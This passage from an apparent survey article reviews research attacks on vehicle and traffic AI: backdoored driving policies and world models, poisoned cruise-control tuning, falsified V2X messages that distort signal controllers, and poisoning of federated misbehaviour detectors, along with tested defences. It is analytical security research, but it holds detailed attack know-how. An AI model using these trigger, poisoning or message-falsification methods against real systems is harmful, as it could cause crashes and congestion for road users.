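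Adding near misses to the training data reduced the share of tests with similar but harmless traffic in which the car failed to reach its destination from 78–100% to 0–13%. These figures measure false activation imperfectly because they include every failure, whether or not the car performed the attacker's chosen action. Near misses that are too close to the trigger can weaken the attack. When the researchers allowed closer ones on the easy task, the attack's success rate fell from 90–100% to 79–91%, probably because nearly identical scenes now had opposite answers.

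Chen and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of the policies in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, so each action changed what the car observed next. The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination when the chosen action was a left turn. The ranges cover three trigger patterns, with 100 runs each.

| Task | Clean policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, trigger present |
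|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

The simplest pattern, two cars passing together, worked every time. The most complex one, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, had the lowest success rates. On the hard task, the poisoned policies failed more often than the clean one even when no trigger was present, which might make a careful developer suspicious.

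The table lacks one control, a clean policy facing the trigger vehicles. The low failure rates with near misses make it unlikely that the surrounding traffic alone caused the crashes, but that control would have shown whether it did.

The attack's success also depended on the learning algorithm. Across three algorithms and three difficulty levels, the failure rate with the trigger was 69–100% in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, a policy that imitates recorded actions failed the hard task 31% of the time with the trigger and 35% without it. The trigger still increased that policy's average deviation from a clean policy's path about twelvefold and reduced its total reward from 219 to 193.

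### How rare is the trigger on real roads?

Chen and colleagues looked for their three patterns in a sample of 50,000 records from NGSIM, the set of filmed vehicle trajectories used in the lane-change experiment. Two cars passing together accounted for 0.13% of all passing events. The other two patterns were rarer, at 0.10% and 0.065%, although the researchers had to use an approximate denominator for them.

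These rates are low for one car but not for a fleet. If other vehicles pass a car 20 times a day, that car would encounter the two-car pattern about once every five or six weeks. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter it about 26 times a day. If the backdoor worked as reliably as in the simulator, the company would soon notice a series of unexplained left turns, though perhaps only after people had been hurt.

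The attackers also failed to limit the trigger to cars passing at one particular speed. The policy responded across a wide range of speeds, even after they added counterexamples at other speeds.

### A world model that removes a rider

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked VaViM, a video world model, in *BadDreamer*. They divided front-camera recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, into windows of eight frames. The model sees the first four frames, called the context, and learns to predict the other four.

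The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the context frames of the poisoned windows. They left the future frames, which are the model's prediction targets, as recorded, so an attacker does not need to fabricate them. Because the rider is absent from these targets, the model learns that when this rider appears, the road ahead will soon be clear.

The effect on driving comes through the link between two models. In simplified form,

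H = F(context frames) and path = G(H, route command),

where F is the world model, H is its internal representation of the future, and G is VaVAM, the module that plans the car's path. Suppose the camera sees the rider approaching. The poisoned F produces an H that represents an empty road, and G plans from H. The car continues straight ahead, although a clean version of the system would steer away from the rider. VaVAM's own training data contain only correct paths, so an engineer who checked them would find nothing wrong.

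The table gives the results when the test rider, or a similar object, appeared in the context frames. A plan counted as unsafe if the car kept going where it should have yielded.

| World model and object in view | Object absent from predicted video | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
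| 5% poisoned, blue-clothed rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The yellow rider was by far the most effective trigger, but similar objects also led to both errors in a quarter to a third of cases, compared with an eighth for the clean model with the yellow rider. A developer who tested the system on a varied set of cyclists might therefore discover the problem without knowing the trigger. The backdoor was weaker when the yellow rider appeared in only some of the context frames, where both errors occurred in 64.8% of cases.

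On ordinary scenes, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both video quality and path accuracy. There is no obvious reason why poisoning would improve either score, so the clean and poisoned training runs may have differed in other ways, or the scores may vary considerably from run to run.

The number of test cases is also unclear. The appendix lists 28 validation windows for the attack with 5% poisoning, but 92.5% of 28 is not a whole number. Most of the percentages would fit a test with 80 cases. With only 80 cases, the difference between 86% and 92% could easily be due to chance, although the gap between the clean and poisoned models would still be large.

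All of these tests were open-loop, meaning that the system planned a path from recorded video but the plan did not change the later frames. The results therefore do not show how often a car would hit the rider. A moving car would make new predictions as the rider came closer, and other sensors or an emergency brake might intervene. Shuai and colleagues tested one system and one kind of trigger, and they leave defences to future work.

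### A backdoor in ordinary cruise control

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a controller that has no neural network. Adaptive cruise control often uses a classical feedback controller with only a few parameters, which engineers can tune from recorded drives. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered such recordings so that the tuned controller overreacted to a particular rhythm of speeding up and slowing down.

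The attack uses the controller's gain at each frequency. If a disturbance oscillates with amplitude A and the controlled system responds with amplitude B, the gain is B/A. The attacker searches for small changes to the data that make the highest gain as large as possible while keeping the controller stable. This is another bi-level problem, in which tuning the controller is the inner optimisation.

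To use the backdoor, the attacker drives ahead of an innocent car and repeatedly accelerates and brakes. The innocent car's cruise control repeats the pattern, which passes it to the victim's car behind. The victim's car overreacts and hits the innocent car, while the attacker drives away.

In the CARLA simulator, the attacker's gentler manoeuvres caused a crash in 33% of tests with one type of controller and 78% with another. More forceful manoeuvres caused a crash every time, while unpoisoned controllers never crashed. The trigger did not have to be exact, since moderate random errors in the attacker's driving did not reduce the number of crashes. The researchers did not measure how often oscillations in ordinary traffic would have the same effect.

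They also tested the attack in a laboratory on two small robot cars travelling at about 1 metre per second. The weakest manoeuvre caused a collision in half of the tests and the stronger ones in all of them, while the clean controller again had no collisions. This is better physical evidence than the other experiments provide, but far from a test on a road.

An automated search for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash in 60 runs. At every step, the search tool chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision. The trigger instead lets the gap grow first and then closes it quickly.

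### Why inspecting images is not enough

A backdoor trigger made of traffic behaviour is not visible in a single camera frame, so searching the images for a recurring unusual sticker or patch would not reveal it. Each frame shows ordinary cars in ordinary positions, and the pattern lies in how they move relative to one another over time. Some of the data contain no images. The congestion controller, for instance, learns from speeds and positions, and its triggers use values that are each plausible on their own.

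Many backdoor detectors also rely on operations designed for images, such as laying one picture over another. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two methods that can work with traffic data. Spectral signatures look for statistical outliers, and activation clustering checks whether poisoned samples form a separate group in the model's internal responses. Neither could distinguish the triggers from genuine data. Penalising large weights during training did not prevent the crash either.

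Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act during training. The first smooths the recorded actions, making sudden movements more gradual. When the attacker's chosen action was braking, this reduced the failure rate from 100% to 21–31%, which is close to the normal rate on the medium and hard tasks. When it was a left turn, the failure rate stayed at 100%. The second defence limits the influence of unusual training samples and adds random noise. It did not change the failure rate for either action, perhaps because the poisoned samples did not influence training in an unusual way.

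Burbano and colleagues had more success with classical controllers. Penalising large parameters lowered the highest gain in three of four cases, but one cruise controller still amplified the trigger about fivefold. A stronger method tunes the controller against every possible alteration up to a chosen size. It guarantees that

highest gain < γ whenever no data value has changed by more than ε.

Here γ is the limit the engineer sets and ε is the largest alteration the engineer expects. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations and depends on a simplified linear model of the vehicle. The method applies to only one of the two controller types.

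*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* recommends inspecting datasets by hand. For driving policies, checking the response may be more useful than searching for the trigger. In the training samples for the insurance attack, the car is little more than a second from a collision, yet the recorded action is to accelerate. A simple rule could flag such samples even if the trigger is unknown. Similarly, a program that tracks objects through BadDreamer's poisoned windows should detect a rider who disappears without leaving the camera's view or passing behind anything.

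These checks would produce some false alarms, since drivers sometimes make sudden manoeuvres and parked vans sometimes hide cyclists. They would also work less well against the congestion backdoor, because braking behind a slower car looks like normal caution. None of the experiments tested these checks.

### How false logs could enter training

The most plausible route depends on which part of the log the attacker must change. Chen and colleagues assume a dishonest annotation company with access to the whole dataset. nuScenes credits an outside company for labelling its data, but annotators mainly label the objects around the car. The steering and throttle values normally come from the car, and the developer can calculate the reward. An annotator could alter these values only if the developer gave them unusually broad access.

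A supplier of complete driving logs or someone who distributes an altered copy of a public dataset would be better placed. Burbano and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could compromise the data recorders in a company's test vehicles. This would let the attacker falsify measurements before anyone else saw them, but it requires access to the vehicles or their software.

World models may be exposed to poisoning when a developer fine-tunes an existing one on a smaller set of recordings, because 5% of that set is much easier to supply than 5% of a large company's entire archive. Even so, the BadDreamer experiment used 2,613 poisoned training windows, and the rider had to match the lighting, weather and motion in each scene.

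An attacker who only drives near a company's recording vehicles would struggle to poison a driving policy. The attacker could perform the trigger, but the company's driver would normally respond safely, so the log would pair the trigger with a correct action. The attacker also could not make a real rider vanish between two frames.

Trajectory predictors are a possible exception, because their training labels are what other vehicles did next. An attacker could repeatedly perform an unusual manoeuvre near a recording vehicle and then always turn the same way. The log would then contain both the trigger and the label without any tampering. The difficulty would be encountering the recording fleet often enough to influence a large dataset. The experiments described here do not test this attack.

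Developers can reduce the other risks by recording where each log came from and comparing purchased or shared copies with the original vehicle data. Burbano and colleagues also recommend auditing data sources. These checks would not have stopped the attack on the congestion controller, because the attacker supplied the trained model. A buyer would have to test that model's behaviour or train a replacement on trusted data.

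## Connected-vehicle messages: misleading traffic signals

Attacks on driving logs depend on access to a developer's training data. Attacks on connected traffic signals can require much less access, because some newer controllers time their green lights using basic safety messages, which any connected car within radio range can send. Digital certificates show that a message came from a registered device, but not that the car's reported position is correct. Most attacks on these controllers are therefore decision-time falsification.

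### From messages to green times

The most closely studied controller is the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), whose development the US Department of Transportation sponsored. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) describe its workings in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. A roadside unit at the junction receives the messages and estimates when each car will reach the stop line. For a moving car, as Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, the estimate is

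arrival time = distance to the stop line / speed.

The unit enters the cars in a table with one row for each second of arrival time, up to 130 seconds, and one column for each of the junction's eight phases. A phase is the signal for one movement, such as northbound traffic turning left. Cars already queuing go in the row for zero seconds. A planning algorithm then searches for the order and length of green lights that minimize total delay, where each car's delay is the time it leaves the queue minus the time it arrives. The plan consists of stages, which serve the two streets alternately. The controller carries out the first stage and then plans again with new messages.

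This method works well only if nearly every car sends messages. Otherwise, the controller would favour the connected cars and ignore the rest. When fewer than 95% of cars are connected, I-SIG therefore infers the others from the ones it can hear. It treats the farthest stopped connected car in each lane as the end of the queue and assumes that cars fill the space in front of it:

queued cars = queue length / 6.56 m.

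It also adds unseen cars where a connected car seems to be slowing down behind something. If the total is still too low for the known share of connected cars, it adds more to the free-flowing traffic. For example, if there are 20 connected cars and their share is 25%, the total should be 80 cars.

When some cars lack the equipment to send messages, one message can represent many cars. A single car that falsely reports having stopped 262 metres back in an empty lane makes the signal system estimate a queue of 40 cars. The US Department of Transportation estimated that it would take 25–30 years for 95% of vehicles to carry the equipment, even if it were required in every new light vehicle.

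### What one late car costs

A false car can also do harm without any inference if its reported arrival is late. In this invented example, the main street's green would normally end after 14 seconds, when its last real car has passed. Changing the lights takes another 6 seconds, so the cross street has a red light for 20 seconds. A car arrives on the cross street every 4 seconds, and one leaves every 2 seconds once the light is green. An attacker reports a false car that will reach the main street's stop line after 34 seconds, and the controller extends the green to serve it.

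| | Without the false car | With the false car |
|---|---|---|
| Main street's green | 14 s | 34 s |
| Cross street's red | 20 s | 40 s |
| Cars waiting when the cross street turns green | 5 | 10 |
| Time needed to clear the queue | 20 s | 40 s |
| Total delay on the cross street | 100 vehicle-seconds | 400 vehicle-seconds |

The total delay is half the longest queue multiplied by the time during which there is a queue. For a red light of length r, an arrival rate λ and a departure rate μ, this gives

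total delay = λr² / 2(1 − λ/μ).

Doubling the red therefore quadruples the delay. The false car adds 300 vehicle-seconds of delay for real drivers, whereas making one real late car wait for the next green might delay its driver by a minute. A controller that minimises total delay should make the late car wait, but I-SIG's default settings prevent this.

### One attacking car against I-SIG

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the message equipment in one car, which may be the attacker's own. The car signs its messages with its genuine identity and falsifies only its position and speed. It could be parked at a nearby petrol station rather than driving in traffic. The attacker knows the planning algorithm and its settings, receives the same messages as the roadside unit, and uses a laptop to work out which false message would cause the most delay. Separate hardware enforces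 the minimum and maximum green times, so the attacker can trigger only signal plans that the controller could legitimately produce.

The researchers simulated a typical four-way junction with medium traffic and saved 873 snapshots of the traffic when I-SIG had to make a plan. For each snapshot, they tried every combination of false arrival time and phase, about a thousand, and calculated the delay to the real cars. With every car connected, the most damaging message raised total delay by 68.1% on average. It increased delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, even though a typical snapshot contained about a hundred cars.

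The cause was I-SIG's default of planning only two stages, in which each phase appears only once. The algorithm first selects the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. Because the plan has no second green for a very late car, the algorithm extends that car's green phase and sometimes the phases before it. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage.

I-SIG's developers limited planning to two stages because a plan must be ready within the minimum green time, usually 5–7 seconds, and planning three stages took the roadside unit more than three seconds. The limit seemed to do little harm, since without an attack, two-stage planning caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning.

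### What the 23.4% figure measures

The study's best-known result is that one car can make traffic 23.4% worse than it would be without I-SIG. The measure is total vehicle delay, and the baseline is a junction without the system. Earlier tests had found that I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6%, so the calculation is

(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) = 1.234.

Compared with I-SIG working normally, the increase is the full 68.1%.

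The 23.4% figure therefore combines two separate results. The researchers did not directly compare an attacked junction with one without I-SIG. The 68.1% is close to a worst case, because it uses the most damaging false message for each snapshot and the algorithm's own forecast of delay. But a more realistic test gave a similar figure. Chen and colleagues filmed an hour of afternoon traffic at a real junction, reproduced it in the simulator and attacked every planning decision for an hour, with only a few seconds to choose each message. Delay rose by 66.7%, which would make it about 22% higher than without I-SIG.

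The table compares the two experiments. Each figure is the increase in total delay over I-SIG without an attack.

| Connected cars | Stages planned | One decision attacked, typical junction | Continuous attack, real junction's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 5 | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 2 | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| 75% | 5 | 33.5% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| 50% | 5 | 34.6% | 193.3% |
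| 25% | 2 | 60.6% | 46.2% |
| 25% | 5 | 34.3% | 133.2% |

When every car is connected, planning five stages almost solves the problem. The attacker can still make the controller open a phase that nobody needs or extend a green by a few seconds, but the harm is limited.

With fewer connected cars, the attacker can fake a queue instead. Attacking a single decision increases the delay by about a third, but the effect builds up under continuous attack. A five-stage plan may postpone some cars to a later green, and by then the attacker has sent another false message. In the simulation, left-turning cars filled their short lane and blocked the through lanes beside it. The controller counted more than 80 cars in the through lanes, many of them fake, and gave the left turn only its minimum green, so the blockage kept returning. In one run, about half the cars that arrived on the worst approach after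 the jam began needed nearly three minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute, and 22% needed more than seven minutes.

### Learning a stand-in for the controller

I-SIG's code is public, but a commercial controller's may not be. Huang and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor its settings and has to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the controller. The attacker can observe all the data needed for training, because cars broadcast their movements and the roadside unit broadcasts the state of the signals and the time remaining.

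The surrogate consisted of two decision trees, which predict green times through a series of if–then rules. Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,206 planning decisions from 30 hours of simulated I-SIG traffic. They tried six measures as inputs, including queue length and flow, and kept the two that improved its predictions, which were the number of approaching cars and the arrival time of the last one. With these inputs, it predicted the length of a stage to within 1.3 seconds on average. When it ran the signals in place of I-SIG, delay rose by only 1.5%.

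The attacker then solves

maximise over X_a: ‖f(X_o) − f(X_a)‖,

where f is the surrogate, X_o the observed traffic measures and X_a the measures after the attacker has added false cars. X_a must be achievable, since a false car can lengthen a queue but not shorten it. In five-hour simulations, one false car per planning decision raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%.

These increases are much smaller than the 68.1% in the earlier study, but the attacker's ignorance of the algorithm may not be the main reason. The junctions and traffic were different, and green phases could last no longer than 30 seconds. The attacker also maximised the change in the signal plan instead of the delay, and a large change in the plan does not always cause a large delay. An attacker who used the surrogate to predict delay might cause longer delays.

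### Invented cars and colluding drivers

An attacker needs several valid certificates, or a system that does not check them, to invent several cars in a Sybil attack. *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) targets a controller that allocates green time according to how long cars have waited. Irfan and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find a suitable rate of false cars, which earlier attackers had found by trial and error.

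At each step, the agent observes the number of cars on each approach, the current phase and the time left in it. It then adds no false cars, one, or two on opposite approaches. Its reward is

total waiting time − 0.2 × action number.

The second term penalizes the effort of the attack, and the actions run from 0 to 10. The penalty is a crude measure of effort, because action 10 adds one car and action 5 adds two, yet action 10 has twice the penalty. The researchers also removed the false cars from the simulated road before they could obstruct real ones, which earlier work had not done. Leaving them in would exaggerate the harm, since a radio message cannot block a lane. The researchers report that the agent learned an effective policy for creating congestion.

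*Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) extends the Sybil attack to three junctions run by one learned controller, and adds false cars at a different rate at each one.

Drivers might also send false messages to save themselves time. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated this in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, using 493 cars on Monaco's road network, where learned controllers ran 30 sets of signals. Thirty of the cars colluded, and each could report itself as up to ten cars. They had no information about how the controllers worked, but learned from experience how many cars to report.

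| Reports from the 30 colluding cars | Their average wait | Other cars' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always ten cars | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Learned and coordinated | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

Collusion cut the group's waiting time by 92.5% and raised everyone else's by about 62%. But always claiming to be ten cars achieved 94% of that saving without any learning. This matters because Qu and colleagues estimate that a thousand rounds of practice on real roads would take at least a year. The average saving shrank as the group grew, so a successful group has some reason to keep others out.

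### How little the attacker needs to know

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) examined how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked a learned controller at a simulated junction based on one in Cologne. The controller received the queue length and the longest wait in each of eight lanes. The attacker could only add false cars to the two lanes of one approach, up to ten per lane.

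| Attack | What the attacker knows | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s |
| Random additions to the queue | Nothing about the controller | 9.8 s |
| Surrogate trained on one approach | That approach and the signal phases | 15.4 s |
| Surrogate trained on the whole junction | All approaches and the signal phases | 16.7 s |
| Always report the longest queue allowed | Nothing about the controller | 17.5 s |

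The surrogate trained on one approach predicted the controller's choice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for the one trained on the whole junction, but attacks using either did similar damage. In a separate comparison, even an attacker with full access to the controller's internal weights raised the average wait only to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for an attacker using the one-approach surrogate. This is because an attacker who can add cars to only one approach nearly always does best by adding as many as possible.

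The average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The controller gave the attacker's approach 66% of the green time instead of 46%. Saleh and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack on five separately trained controllers, and the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the main example was more vulnerable than most.

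As with I-SIG, the attacked controller should be compared with fixed signal timings, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. Even with 20 false cars per lane, the surrogate attack raised the wait only to 27.2 seconds, so the attacked controller still did better than one that ignored traffic. A well-tuned fixed plan might narrow the gap, but the result suggests that an attack does not always cancel the benefit of a connected controller.

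Saleh and colleagues also assume the attacker has more access than "one attacker" suggests. Their attacker either controls a device that reports the whole approach's queue or has several false identities. They do not claim that one certified car can pass for ten.

### Poisoning a controller during training

These learned controllers were already trained when the attacks began. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* instead describes a driving-triggered backdoor that is inserted during training and makes the controller consider only the waiting time of the attacker's car.

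An attacker might also corrupt the reward from which a controller learns. The Cologne controller's reward for each ten-second interval is

(fall in total waiting time) / 200 + (fall in total queue length) / 40,

with waiting time in seconds. Saleh and colleagues calculated it from the true traffic, but a controller that kept learning on the road might have to use reported queues. An attacker could then report 20 false cars and withdraw them when the approach turned green. The second term would rise by 20/40 = 0.5, as if the controller had cleared 20 real cars, and repeated rewards of this kind could teach it to favour that approach. This is an inference from the formula and not a tested attack.

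To defend against colluding drivers, Qu and colleagues recommend updating controllers often, so that the drivers have to keep relearning how to deceive them. However, each update that uses unfiltered messages from the road also gives the attacker another opportunity to poison the training data.

### Merging, platooning and shared perception

Other functions use V2X messages to coordinate the movements of individual cars, so false data can cause collisions as well as delay. In cooperative merging, cars on a motorway and its slip road exchange positions and speeds to agree on which car goes first. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2021) proposes two attack strategies that are hard to detect by looking for inconsistencies in the data. Checking whether a car's reported speed matches its change in position may therefore not be enough to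 detect them.

In a platoon, cars drive close together and use messages to react to braking before their own sensors detect it. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that false messages can make a platoon unstable, and Chen and colleagues cite another study in which they could cause rear-end collisions. Collisions are possible because the gap is short. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres. If the car in front brakes to a halt while its messages report a constant speed, and the follower starts braking equally hard one second later, the delay adds 30 metres to the follower's stopping distance. The follower then hits the car in front unless its radar or camera overrides the messages sooner.

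Shared perception, also called cooperative perception, lets vehicles pool what their sensors detect, including cars that send no messages of their own. Traffic signals can use the pooled data, which might reduce the need to infer unseen cars. But sharing this data also lets an attacker report vehicles other than its own. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) trained a black-box attacker by reinforcement learning and found it effective against a learned controller that used shared perception.

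### Checking whether a car is plausible

One defence is to look for cars that behave oddly. Huang and colleagues note that a car must report a low speed to claim a very late arrival, which may look different from normal driving. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking reports against a limit on how fast a queue can grow. If at most one car can join a lane every two seconds, a report that the queue grew by ten cars in ten seconds must be partly false.

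Chen and colleagues doubt that such checks are enough when the attacker's messages are the only evidence about the attacker's car. A careful attacker can make an invented trajectory look normal, and a queue that grows slowly would stay within the growth limit. The attack on I-SIG's queue estimate needs only one car that appears to have stopped far back in its lane, and cars often stop there in heavy traffic.

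Huang and colleagues also consider adding random variation to the signal timings to make it harder for an attacker to learn a surrogate. This would cause some delay even without an attack, and it would do nothing against an attacker who simply reports the longest queue allowed. In Cologne, that attack was at least as damaging as the surrogate attack.

### Checking messages against the road

The strength of a car's radio signal provides some independent evidence of its distance. The ramp-merging paper describes an earlier method that checks the car's claimed distance against this evidence. A car parked beside the roadside unit would then have difficulty claiming to be 250 metres away. The attacker could transmit more weakly to appear farther away, but deceiving several receivers in different places would be harder.

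Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on checking messages against sensors that the road authority controls. Many junctions already have vehicle detectors under the stop line. If I-SIG infers a queue of 40 cars in a lane, the queue should take about 80 seconds to clear, with one car crossing every two seconds. If the detector counts three cars and then nothing, most of the queue was false. The first false message would still waste some green time, but the controller could end the phase early and give less weight to that sender's later messages. A camera could show that the lane was empty before the light changed. Chen and colleagues did not build such a check, and they leave open how to make one both accurate and hard to evade. *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) later presented a method for detecting attacks on I-SIG.

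In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) modelled an attacker who can also falsify the detector readings. They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's traffic data, and added false amounts to the vehicle counts that learned controllers received. Without an attack, the controllers did better than fixed timings, but their performance worsened as the false amounts grew. Combining the controllers' rewards locally instead of across the whole network left fewer vehicles stopped during an attack.

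## Vehicle-trained shared models: corrupting federated learning and message checking

Cameras and road detectors can expose a false message only where a road authority has installed them. Elsewhere, vehicles have to judge messages themselves, and researchers increasingly train models to do this. Many propose that vehicles train these models together through federated learning, so that drivers don't have to hand over raw data, but this also prevents anyone else from checking the training data.

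### Why a signed message can be false

V2X standards rely on a public key infrastructure, in which trusted authorities issue digital certificates to vehicles. A vehicle signs each message, and the receiver uses the certificate to confirm that a registered vehicle sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Neither check tests whether the content is true. Boualouache and Engel (2022) point out in *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* that cryptography cannot stop an internal attacker, who is already an authenticated member of the network. The attacker could be an owner who has modified the car's software, or someone who has infected another person's car with malware.

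Certificates also have to protect privacy, because a car that always used the same one would be easy to track. Vehicles therefore use pseudonyms, which are short-lived certificates that outsiders cannot link to one another. According to *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a pseudonym lasts from minutes to hours. Boualouache and Engel warn that a vehicle can misuse its pseudonyms to pose as several vehicles, so a Sybil attack does not require forged certificates.

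Misbehaviour detection checks whether a correctly signed message is also plausible. Once a detector identifies an attacker, the authorities can exclude the attacker from the network.

### How a detector learns what is plausible

A simple detector applies fixed rules, such as comparing a car's reported speed with its change in position, while a learned detector is a classifier that learns its rules from messages labelled benign or malicious.

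Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, trained a detector on an extended version of VeReMi, the dataset of labelled safety messages. They used 64,779 messages from a simulated morning rush hour, each described by 22 features. The malicious vehicles in this part of the dataset flood the radio channel with messages, so the results do not show how well a poisoned detector would recognise false positions, such as those that mislead traffic signals.

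The simulator's labels are correct because the simulation sets which vehicles are malicious. On a real road, the labels would have to come from another source, such as an older detector or an investigation after an incident, and anyone who controlled that source could poison the training data. They could relabel malicious messages as benign, which would train the detector to let an attack through, or relabel benign messages as malicious, which could lead the authorities to exclude honest vehicles.

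### Federated averaging

In federated learning, a server sends the current model θ to a selection of vehicles. Each vehicle trains the model on its own data and returns the result. The server then combines the results by federated averaging:

θ_new = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ.

Δₖ is the update from vehicle k, the difference between its trained model and θ. nₖ is the number of training samples the vehicle reports, and n is the total for all selected vehicles. The server repeats the process for many rounds.

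Some versions of federated learning have no server. In the message-checking experiment, each vehicle averaged its model with those of its neighbours, and improvements spread from car to car. Of the 100 simulated vehicles, 94 had training data, ranging from 86 to 2,514 messages each. They classified 68% of messages correctly on average when they trained alone, and 80% when they shared models.

### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

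An attacker can corrupt this process in two ways. One is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a vehicle's local data but not its software, so the vehicle trains as instructed and sends the genuine result of training on bad data. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), one such attack, label flipping, requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or the overall data distribution.

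An attacker who controls the training software can instead send any update, which researchers call model poisoning. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* that model poisoning can reproduce the effect of any data poisoning attack. It is therefore at least as powerful, but it requires more skill and computing power.

Suppose that ten vehicles with equal amounts of data each send an update for one parameter. Nine send +1 and the attacker sends −20. The average is

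(9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1,

so one vehicle has reversed the direction of learning. The median of the ten values is still +1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values averages eight updates of +1, so it is also +1.

An update as extreme as −20 suggests manipulation. Ordinary training on flipped labels might produce −1, which would lower the average only to 0.8. An attacker who relies on poisoned data therefore usually needs more vehicles or more rounds, but the resulting updates are harder to distinguish from honest ones.

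### Poisoning a shared message checker

Demir and colleagues reversed the training labels in 25, 47 or 70 of the 94 vehicles, choosing those with the highest accuracy when training alone. In a follow-up, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), Demir, Erpek and colleagues changed malicious labels to benign but left benign labels unchanged. The table shows the results when the attacker flipped every eligible label. For the last column, the researchers chose vehicles that tended to belong to large connected groups.

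| Poisoned vehicles | Share of vehicles with data | Average accuracy, all labels reversed | Malicious messages accepted, only malicious labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | – |
| 25 | 27% | 74% | 56% |
| 47 | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| 70 | 74% | 53% | 84% |

With half of the vehicles poisoned, average accuracy was slightly lower than the 68% vehicles achieved by training alone on clean data. This average includes the poisoned vehicles, so it does not show how much accuracy an honest vehicle lost by taking part. The one-way attack is harder to notice because it makes the detector better at accepting benign messages. The detector accepted 90% of benign messages when 70 vehicles were poisoned, compared with 76% when 25 were.

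Sharing models also weakened attacks. The follow-up tested a backdoor triggered by a particular false position. When a vehicle trained alone, altering 10% of its data made the backdoor work 94% of the time. When the vehicles shared models, poisoning ten of them made it work only about 20% of the time, and reaching 90% required poisoning 70.

As a defence against label flipping, the researchers divided each vehicle's messages into two clusters and removed those labelled benign that lay closer to the malicious cluster. This filter found 78% of the altered messages but also flagged 27% of the benign ones. The test set had 1,582 messages, of which 443 were altered. If the rest were benign, the filter would remove about 346 altered messages and 308 benign ones. It improved the detection of malicious messages by 23% on average, but this version used the labels from before the attack, which a real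 defender might not have.

A later attack leaves the labels unchanged. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the benign messages on each compromised vehicle. They replaced the most informative features with values typical of the most extreme malicious messages, so the detector learned to treat those values as benign. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed, while the attack's success grew with the number of compromised vehicles. The values work much like a trigger, because the researchers measured success by inserting them into malicious test messages, although they describe the attack as having no explicit trigger.

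Their defence gives each message labelled benign a suspicion score, which rises if the message resembles malicious ones, has mostly malicious neighbours, fits the model badly or is nearly identical to many others. The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and may delete others. This kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Both defences run on the vehicle before it trains. They can help when someone has altered the vehicle's data, but an attacker who controls its software could switch them off. A network with untrusted members also has to check the updates they send.

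### Poisoning shared perception models

In an early example for perception, Chow and Liu (2021) describe three ways to corrupt a jointly trained object detector. The attacker can give an object the wrong class, move or resize the box around it, or mark it as absent. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested these attacks with 100 participants, and the server selected ten of them in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants altered only the labels of people in the images.

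The table gives the detector's average precision for people, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed people and false detections. Without an attack, the score was 52.4.

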